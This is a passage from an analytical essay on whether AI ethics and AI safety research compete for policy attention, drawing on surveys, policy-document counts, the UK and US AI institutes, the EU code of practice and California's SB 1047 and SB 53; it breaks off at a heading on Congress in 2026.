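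Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children also ranked high, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract slightly exaggerates when it calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics". Trippenbach and colleagues also report that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

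With so few people interested in extinction, the topic seems unlikely to have crowded out many of their other concerns. But the test ranked messages against each other and did not examine whether hearing one makes another less persuasive. The results also give AI ethics researchers little encouragement. None of the six themes was discrimination, and the nearest one, inequality, was among those that people more often picked as least compelling. Jobs and children are present concerns, but not the ones fairness researchers have mainly studied.

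Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take existential risk seriously, recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope this will build support for regulation that also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This strategy draws attention to present harms, whereas critics fear that talk of existential risk draws it away. Ethics researchers might still object if the resulting laws did little for the people whose problems were used to win support.

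### Budgets, staff and time

A survey experiment can't settle whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions, because a voter can become more worried about both extinction and biased hiring software, while institutions have to divide limited time and staff. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to choose which topics to cover, and an official can't inspect hiring software while writing a briefing on loss of control over AI. Funding and staff can increase, but usually only after someone has won an argument about the next budget.

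Institutions also choose whom to consult, and Kak's complaint is about that choice. If ministers believe the main danger is a future system that escapes control, they will invite people who build or test advanced models, and those people will naturally suggest more work on such models. A small shift in attention at the start could then last for years, even if the public's concerns never changed.

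Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that something like this crowding out happened in international policy. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harm researchers have documented and the subjects governments discuss. Their main examples are Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among large economies. They write that both prioritized speculative global catastrophes and defined safety in narrow, technical terms.

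Their evidence for the research side of the gap is substantial. They reviewed 167 papers on large, general-purpose AI models and sorted the problems into 14 categories, from discrimination and misinformation to worker exploitation and environmental damage. Governments therefore had plenty of research on present harms available to them. The policy side is mostly asserted, because they describe the two initiatives but do not count agenda items, speakers or money.

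The summit's programme partly supports their claim. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise other harms, but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to address them. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming even though air pollution also matters. This division of labour is reasonable if national governments do handle present harms, but the summit's agenda can't show whether they did.

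Some institutions resisted letting existential risk crowd out present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. (The paper itself argues that neither camp's picture of AI harm suits poorer countries.) These cases refute the claim that talk of extinction drove everything else off the agenda, but they can't show whether present harms would have received more time without it.

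To find out, researchers would need records of staff, spending and hearing time, sorted by type of harm, from before and after extinction became a prominent subject. They would also need a comparison with similar institutions that paid it less attention. If P is the number of staff working on present harms in an agency that took up existential risk, and C is the number in a comparison agency, the estimated effect is

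(P after − P before) − (C after − C before).

Suppose two agencies each start with 40 people working on present harms. The first takes up existential risk and ends with 44, while the second does not and ends with 52. The estimated effect of taking up existential risk is 4 − 12 = −8 people. A minister could truthfully deny having neglected present harms, because the first agency added staff to work on them, but it probably has eight fewer than it would have had otherwise.

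A fair comparison is hard to find because governments that take up existential risk may differ in other ways, such as having more AI companies. Researchers should also record each agency's total AI budget, because the estimate could be positive if concern about existential risk brought in enough new money. Some of the necessary information is public, including the documents and institutional changes that the next section examines.

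### Does alarm about catastrophe help?

Some people argue the reverse, that fear of catastrophe draws attention to every kind of harm from AI. Swoboda and colleagues find this intuitive, since anyone who asks how AI could cause a disaster must consider many routes, including misuse and bad regulation. The experiments offer only weak support. In Study 1, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, but in Study 3 the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

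Warnings of human extinction from AI reached a far larger audience in September 2026 than in 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a post, viewed more than 110 million times, in which Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing on the dangers of AI.

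The finding that extinction attracts little interest is now dated, because Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test almost a year before this episode. But the episode doesn't support the reverse claim. According to Axios, Americans were turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, so fear of extinction can't have caused that earlier change in opinion. The 2025 rise in searches for "AI regulation" also followed a story about a present harm.

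Researchers could separately study how coverage of present harms changed after Coxon's post. The post had a known date and a huge audience, so they could count articles about discrimination, jobs and data centres in the weeks before and after it. The number should fall if talk of existential risk crowds out present harms, and rise if it draws attention to them. Comparing outlets that covered the post heavily with similar outlets that barely mentioned it would help to separate its effect from that of other news that month.

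## What reaches policy documents and public institutions

Nobody appears to have counted government citations of AI ethics and AI safety research separately, so the most direct evidence of which field reaches policymakers is missing. The evidence on what policy documents contain is better. American federal documents mention discrimination more than twice as often as AI systems that pursue their own goals, and they mention security weaknesses far more often than either. In 2025 the British and American governments took discrimination off the agenda of their institutes for testing advanced AI, and a European code gave it a lower priority. Politics explains most of this better than the divide between the two fields does.

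### Citations in policy documents

Researchers who study how science reaches government often use Overton, a database of documents written mainly for or by policymakers, including those from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organisations. Overton's software searches each document for text that looks like a reference, then tries to find the paper in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that most journals give their papers.

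*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Governments produced 85.7% of them. Only 7.7% contained any references to scholarly work, though one document contained 14,633 such references.

That 7.7% doesn't measure how often governments use research, because bills and press notices rarely have reference lists and an official can act on an unpublished briefing. The figure also depends on what Overton collects. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek et al., 2024) uses data from June 2020, when Overton held 2.73 million documents and about 14.5% of them cited a scientific publication. The number of documents with such references therefore rose from about 400,000 to about 1.35 million in five years, while their share of the database almost halved.

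*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) used Overton to study AI policy. It found that the number of AI policy documents had increased substantially since 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organisations. These documents mostly cited research from high-impact journals such as Nature and Science, and the United States was the main producer and funder of that research. The study's main findings don't separate ethics from safety, and no other published study appears to do so.

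Counting each field's policy citations separately would probably make AI ethics look more influential than it is, because Overton is likely to recognise more of its papers. Papers at FAccT and AIES usually have DOIs, although those in the first FAccT proceedings, including Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face classification, don't. Two of the largest machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, generally don't assign DOIs. Preprints usually have DOIs from a different registry, and LessWrong posts have none. If policymakers cited 100 papers from each field, and Overton recognised 90 of the ethics papers but only 40 of the safety papers, ethics would appear to be cited more than twice as often.

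Differences in subject and age would also distort the comparison. Fang and colleagues checked whether policy documents had cited 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019. Policy documents had cited 12.34% of those in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science, and AI ethics contains more social science than AI safety does. Policy documents had cited 6.47% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019, because citations take years to accumulate. Most AI safety papers are very recent. Both fields also depend on conference papers, and policy documents had cited only about 0.4% of these, compared with 4.4% of journal articles.

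A fair study could start from the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already labelled, keep only those Overton can recognise, and compare ethics and safety papers of the same type and year. Matching is feasible on a much larger scale, as *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) links Overton's records to the publication database Scopus in an analysis of 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations. Someone would still have to read the policy documents, because a government may cite a paper to support a decision it has already made.

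### Which risks governance documents cover

A government can regulate biased software without citing any research on it, so it also helps to count the risks that policy documents discuss. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and CSET, does this using AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents by the risks they cover.

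The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to assess which AI risks documents cover. The three most covered risks were governance failure (rules that don't keep pace with AI), security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from interactions between many AI agents, and the devaluation of human work. The result for governance failure is unreliable. The Initiative states on the project's website that the model did not classify this risk accurately enough to support the conclusion. It also found that the model tends to overestimate coverage of a risk when a document uses the language of governance.

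*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for 684 of the documents. These are enacted and proposed U.S. federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A document counts as covering a risk in detail if it describes explicit measures against that risk, typically in at least a paragraph. The table shows some of the 24 risks.

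| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
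| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

More documents mention discrimination than mention AI pursuing its own goals, and nearly four times as many cover discrimination in detail. This is evidence against the idea that fear of uncontrollable AI has pushed discrimination out of federal policy, at least on paper. But the comparison depends on which risk represents AI safety. More documents mention dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a weapon, than mention discrimination, so the same table could be used to argue that either field dominates.

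The order of the table is hard to explain by one field having more influence than the other. Security, robustness, privacy and transparency interest researchers in both fields and many people in neither. The bottom of the list includes the central worry of existential-risk researchers, AI that pursues its own goals, and some of the broadest concerns of ethics researchers, such as inequality. Concentration of power, which worries people in both fields, appears in only 21 documents. Hung and colleagues observe that documents more often cover risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy. They also suggest that officials avoid subjects where it is hard to agree or to assign responsibility. This explanation fits the table better than competition between researchers does, though they did not test it.

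Defence legislation strongly affects such counts. In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Rathinam (2025) analysed 147 AI-related enactments by the US Congress, most of which came from annual defence authorisation acts. Only about five such acts became law in the period they studied, so the AGORA archive must count many sections of the same act as separate documents. The most common risk in these enactments was security, followed by reliability and then safety. "Safety" here has little to do with alignment; one example concerns whether military systems can operate autonomously without GPS.

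Hung and colleagues also give every document equal weight, so a clause about fellowships in hydrology counts as much as a major executive order. They acknowledge this problem. The figures are therefore better for showing which subjects come up often than which ones governments act on.

They compared the documents with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy is to each risk. The median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. Health care was the other sector with a large mismatch. Fairness researchers have studied both sectors for years, including the mortgage applications and the patient-selection algorithm described earlier, so it seems at first that their work has not reached Washington.

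But AGORA generally leaves out laws that aren't specifically about AI. American law has prohibited discrimination in lending since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision, so the count understates the amount of law against biased lending. No comparable older law covers an AI system that escapes its makers' control. A fair comparison of how well governments address the two fields' concerns would have to include these general laws.

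A smaller exercise had a similar result for economic harms. Covi Franklin scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 kinds of risk for *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with a means of enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks received almost no coverage. Companies' own policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced systems. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that a document can discuss a risk while doing little to regulate it.

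### Two international texts

Roytburg and Miller argue that the research divide has already split international policy. They say landmark reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias, and they cite the first International AI Safety Report as their example. They contrast it with UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which they say gives robust guidance on fairness but few practical technical solutions, and ignores long-term catastrophe. They did not measure either text, and their description of the safety report is wrong.

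The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Thirty nations had commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio produced it. Its chapter on risks has 13 main sections under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias has its own section under malfunctions, next to loss of control. The bias section covers discrimination by race, gender, age and disability, and explains why bias is hard to remove. Other sections cover jobs, privacy, copyright and the environment. Silva and Oduro say their own definition of AI safety is narrower than the report's.

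Its authorship doesn't fit the claim either. The contributors listed in Roytburg and Miller's own bibliography include Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the critique of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; Emma Strubell, known for research on the energy that language models use; and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics about forecasts of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction, also contributed. The list doesn't show who had the final say, but researchers from both sides evidently took part.

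The criticism fits the second edition better, though Roytburg and Miller wrote before it appeared in February 2026. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and has eight sections on risks, down from 13. It keeps the sections on loss of control and labour markets, adds one on human autonomy, and drops those on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration. Most of the material it cut was closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

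Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers of the second edition, is a philosopher who works on AI ethics and a co-author of Swoboda and colleagues' analysis of the distraction argument, so the report's narrower scope should not be read as a takeover by safety researchers. Covering fewer subjects also makes a report on fast-moving research easier to keep up to date. But because the report focuses on "emerging" risks, discrimination, which is well established, can drop out without anyone having decided that it is unimportant. Governments that rely mainly on this report would then learn less about it.

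Roytburg and Miller's claim is better supported in the case of UNESCO. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Fairness and non-discrimination form one of its ten principles, and a whole policy chapter is about gender. The text also includes a principle on safety and security, and a provision that governments should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It contains no discussion of human extinction or of advanced AI escaping control. UNESCO has since published methods for assessing a country's readiness and a system's ethical impact, but these are procedures for officials and don't cover how an engineer would change a model.

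This omission has simpler explanations than the research divide, though the divide may have contributed. UNESCO's experts and member states wrote the Recommendation before ChatGPT existed, when few governments took extinction from AI seriously. The organisation is responsible for education, science and culture, so chapters on those subjects are unsurprising. The drafters also did not all come from one camp. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, belonged to the expert group that wrote the first draft. He later signed the Statement on AI Risk and served on the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report.

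### Britain's institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its original plans included research on AI's effects on society as well as on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would study the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to investigate criminal misuse of AI.

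Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Either the institute was already doing little on bias and the announcement made an existing priority official, or the government was playing down a real cut. Records of the institute's staff and projects before and after February 2025 would show which is true.

The timing suggests a political motive. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told other governments that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain and the United States then both declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government was also trying to attract investment, and announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name. Mentioning bias together with freedom of speech is also consistent with a political motive, because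 many American conservatives regarded efforts to reduce bias in AI as censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, and British ministers may have wanted a narrower institute anyway.

The research divide could have made the decision easier to defend. If different experts study bias and weapons and attend different conferences, a minister can stop work on one and present the other as the institute's natural subject. This would be harder if people generally used "AI safety" in the broad sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. The result for AI safety as a field was mixed. The government removed "safety" from the institute's name, but the institute kept its research on loss of control and went on to fund alignment research through its Alignment Project.

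### Discrimination in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, campaigners, academics and governments, and its treatment of discrimination changed during the drafting.

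| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is one of six types of systemic risk |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination is still a listed type |
| Third draft, March 2025 | It moves to a list of additional risks that companies may consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination as an example, but need not always assess it in full |

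The final code requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. A company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides whether its model poses any. The code's requirements on discrimination are therefore stronger than the third draft's but weaker than the first's.

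The research divide is most likely to have mattered in this case, of the three institutional cases, because researchers led the drafting. Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and several other chairs came from AI safety. Their background could explain why loss of control was on the list from the start, but it can't easily explain why discrimination moved down the list. Largely the same people led the work throughout, and their first two drafts included discrimination.

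Another explanation is the wording of the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate as badly as the newest chatbot, so discrimination fits this definition poorly. But the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that models can pose, so the drafters had a legal argument for either including discrimination or leaving it out.

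The drafters were also under pressure from both sides. Technology companies complained that the early drafts demanded more than the Act itself. After the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that the drafters were making protections for fundamental rights voluntary. The final version partly restored those protections, which looks like a political compromise. But without an account of the discussions from the drafters themselves, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the drafters gave to law, lobbying or their own views on which risks matter most.

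Europe deals with discrimination mainly in another part of the Act, which regulates AI systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Leaving discrimination to those rules is reasonable if they work. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. A delay would leave people turned down by biased hiring systems without the protection of those rules for longer.

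### The American standards agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept fairness and safety together in its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, which lists safety and fairness, including the management of harmful bias, among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The Biden administration then placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the agency. Outside organisations could work with the institute by joining a consortium, whose agreement encouraged research on discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth.

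Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Days later he signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, Wired reported that a new agreement NIST had sent its partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The agreement prioritized economic competitiveness and reducing ideological bias.

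In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked it to work on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess AI systems from rival countries. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

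The word "bias" thus stayed in official language, but it now meant political slant, such as a chatbot whose answers favour one party. Counting keywords would not detect this change in meaning. Much right-leaning news coverage of AI also used the word in this way.

The research divide can't explain the March agreement, because the agreement removed the vocabulary of both fields at once. The changes followed an election and came from people who had campaigned against Biden's policy. NIST had treated safety and fairness as parts of one subject, but it still lost both terms within weeks of the change of government. The case gives researchers reason to doubt that closer cooperation would protect both fields' work.

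Washington and London kept much the same work, on cyber-attacks and weapons. Safety researchers have spent years developing tests for these dangers, so a government that wanted to continue the work had methods and staff available. That could be an indirect effect of research on policy. But defence and intelligence officials worried about biological weapons long before anyone worked on AI safety, and they would probably have wanted such tests even if the two research communities had been on good terms.

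## How lawmakers judge whether experts agree

Lawmakers who hear scientists contradict each other about AI may put off a decision, listen only to the advisers they prefer, or stop listening to any of them. But AI laws that failed because experts disagreed are hard to find. In the two best-known American cases, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 and the bills before Congress in late 2026, officials gave other reasons for what they did, and the split between AI ethics and AI safety played little visible part.

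### Why agreement might matter

In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas set out the best-known account of how experts gain influence. In his account, governments that face a technical problem they don't understand turn to an epistemic community, the kind of network that Ahmed and colleagues found in AI safety. By Haas's definition, members must also share a policy goal and beliefs about what causes the problem. They gain influence by explaining the problem to officials, and keep that influence by taking posts in the agencies that deal with the problem. Haas used this account to explain how countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

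Part of this applies to AI. Few ministers can evaluate a claim about loss of control, and some safety researchers have moved into government institutes. But the ozone scientists could tell governments what caused the damage and what to ban. AI ethics and AI safety researchers often explain the same failure differently, and many of the famous scientists who comment on AI bills belong to neither field. Haas's theory is better at explaining what a united community can achieve than what a government does when experts disagree. He also thought that members of a real epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on, and this difference would be a good way to test both fields.

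Most of the evidence on perceived agreement concerns climate change. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, because voters who thought the science was settled would change their views. Later experiments partly support his prediction. In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and higher estimates were associated with more worry and more support for action. In a 2024 study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, the same kind of message corrected people's estimates and slightly increased their worry, but it did not increase their support for public action.

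These experiments tested members of the public, not legislators, who also have staff, donors and party leaders to consider. The 97% figure refers to agreement about the cause of warming that scientists have already measured, whereas much of the dispute about AI concerns events that haven't happened. Climate campaigners were correcting a mistake about what scientists believe, but telling people that AI researchers agree would be misleading unless they do.

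It is not known how much legislators think AI experts agree. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have examined political elites' opinions on AI, and a study of their beliefs about expert opinion would be even more specialised. Researchers' own views are easier to establish.

### What researchers say in surveys

Two large surveys are the usual sources. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers for forecasts, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked about their worries. More recently, two expert panels have estimated particular risks, one for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) and one for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.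 The table also includes Field's smaller survey.

| Survey | When | Sample | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted | The median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, 4.3% of those invited | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
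| Field | Published February 2025 | 111 experts, 10% of those invited | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Panel of 272 experts | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Standing panel of experts | The median expert gave a 1% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid |

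The first two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may worry more about misinformation than about anything else. But a politician could still use them to argue opposite things.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks, but by the same measure only 4.5% of researchers worry most about bias. Adding up related answers gives similar totals for the two fields. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety come to 12.0%, while bias, privacy and inequality come to 12.3%. Both totals are maximums, because one answer could count towards several topics. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), none of which clearly belongs to one field.

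O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, defends her own methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team paid respondents and left risk out of the invitation, so people worried about extinction had less reason to respond at a higher rate than others. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%.

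Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard University nearly the same question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%.

The 2023 survey has other weaknesses. The average answer to its extinction question was 16.2%, while the median was 5%, because some researchers gave far higher figures than the rest. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but argues that they refute the claim that nobody working on AI is worried. Her team also recruited from five large conferences and a journal, but not from FAccT or AIES, so the survey is a poor guide to what ethics researchers think.

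Field's results show how easily someone could exaggerate the disagreement. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Field found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent people may not be able to control. This resembles the factual dispute that Bristow and colleagues described between ethics and safety, but Field found it among machine learning researchers.

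### Why 10% and 1% can both be right

The two expert panels define a catastrophe differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about how likely one is. Saeri and colleagues define it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Some single hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, which is over 800 million people.

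The Institute also asked about a smaller event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If it happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the figures from Saeri and colleagues, although the events still differ.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. This can remove misunderstandings, but it also encourages experts to converge. The study's percentages are averages, so a few very high estimates can raise them. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced the result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, large financial losses or the global collapse of democracy,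 and a hurried reader could easily remember only the deaths.

The panel did not prioritise one field's concerns over the other's. Even assuming practical safeguards were in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber-attacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Experts still disagree substantially. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed earlier forecasts from the Institute's panel and found that about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So when lawmakers hear a wide range of forecasts, only part of that range reflects disagreement.

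Researchers agree more about oversight than about probabilities. Grace and colleagues found broad support for giving more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, almost all researchers thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and two thirds thought the makers of AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which both experts and the American public wanted more regulation.

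People who support regulation aren't necessarily pessimistic about AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Other groups are more pessimistic, or have become so. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts Pew surveyed.

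These surveys are good evidence that researchers want oversight, but they do little to help a legislator choose between two bills, as legislators in California had to.

### California's veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

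Famous scientists took opposite sides on the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so lawmakers could not decide by deferring to the most eminent scientist.

The scientists' disagreement over the bill did not follow the divide between ethics and safety. Li warned that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, and Ng and LeCun also worried that it would harm innovation and open models. None of the three made the ethics researchers' argument that California should deal with discrimination first. The bill's supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, as well as people worried about extinction.

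The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August despite the dispute, but the dispute gave opponents an authority to cite. When Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, announced her opposition, she praised Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI and repeated Li's warning. This is a documented case of a politician choosing an expert, though Pelosi may have opposed the bill regardless of Li's view.

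Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention disagreement among scientists. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but insisted that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

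Newsom was therefore complaining about a lack of evidence, not a lack of agreement. Scientists may disagree because the evidence is poor, but he did not make that argument in his veto message. At a technology conference earlier that month, he had distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones and worried about California's competitiveness. Many commentators attributed the veto to lobbying by technology companies. That is plausible, because several companies had campaigned against the bill and Newsom may not have stated all his motives in the message, but it is an inference.

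An AI bill can fail without a public fight among famous scientists like the one over SB 1047. AB 2930, from the same session, would have regulated discrimination by automated decision systems, a central concern of AI ethics. It died without a final vote, although there had been no such fight over it.

### From the working group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help California develop safeguards for advanced AI: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group included a prominent opponent of the bill but none of its best-known scientific supporters, so critics could reasonably suspect Newsom of choosing advisers who agreed with him.

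In its final report, published in June 2025, Newsom's group took no position on particular bills but recommended greater transparency, outside assessment of models, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The group was uncertain whether the most extreme warnings were right, but argued that if they were, the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious. It also argued that good policy must consider predicted harms as well as observed ones, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

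Expert disagreement therefore had a clearer role in the report than in the veto. The group favoured measures that would produce better evidence, such as making companies disclose their tests and report accidents, rather than trying to settle who was right about catastrophe. These measures are useful under either view. The report also discussed the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies had known more than the public about the dangers of their products. In such cases, outsiders may disagree partly because those with the best information have withheld it.

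Wiener then revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it one year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it omits SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements.

The text of SB 53 cites the working group, so the experts' influence on the law is documented. It is less clear why the law is weaker than SB 1047. Uncertainty about catastrophe is a good reason to start with disclosure, but the working group's report also favoured outside verification, so expert doubt doesn't easily explain the missing audits. Lighter rules also faced less resistance from the industry, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Lawmakers could have arrived at a law like SB 53 for either reason.

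### Congress in the autumn of 2026

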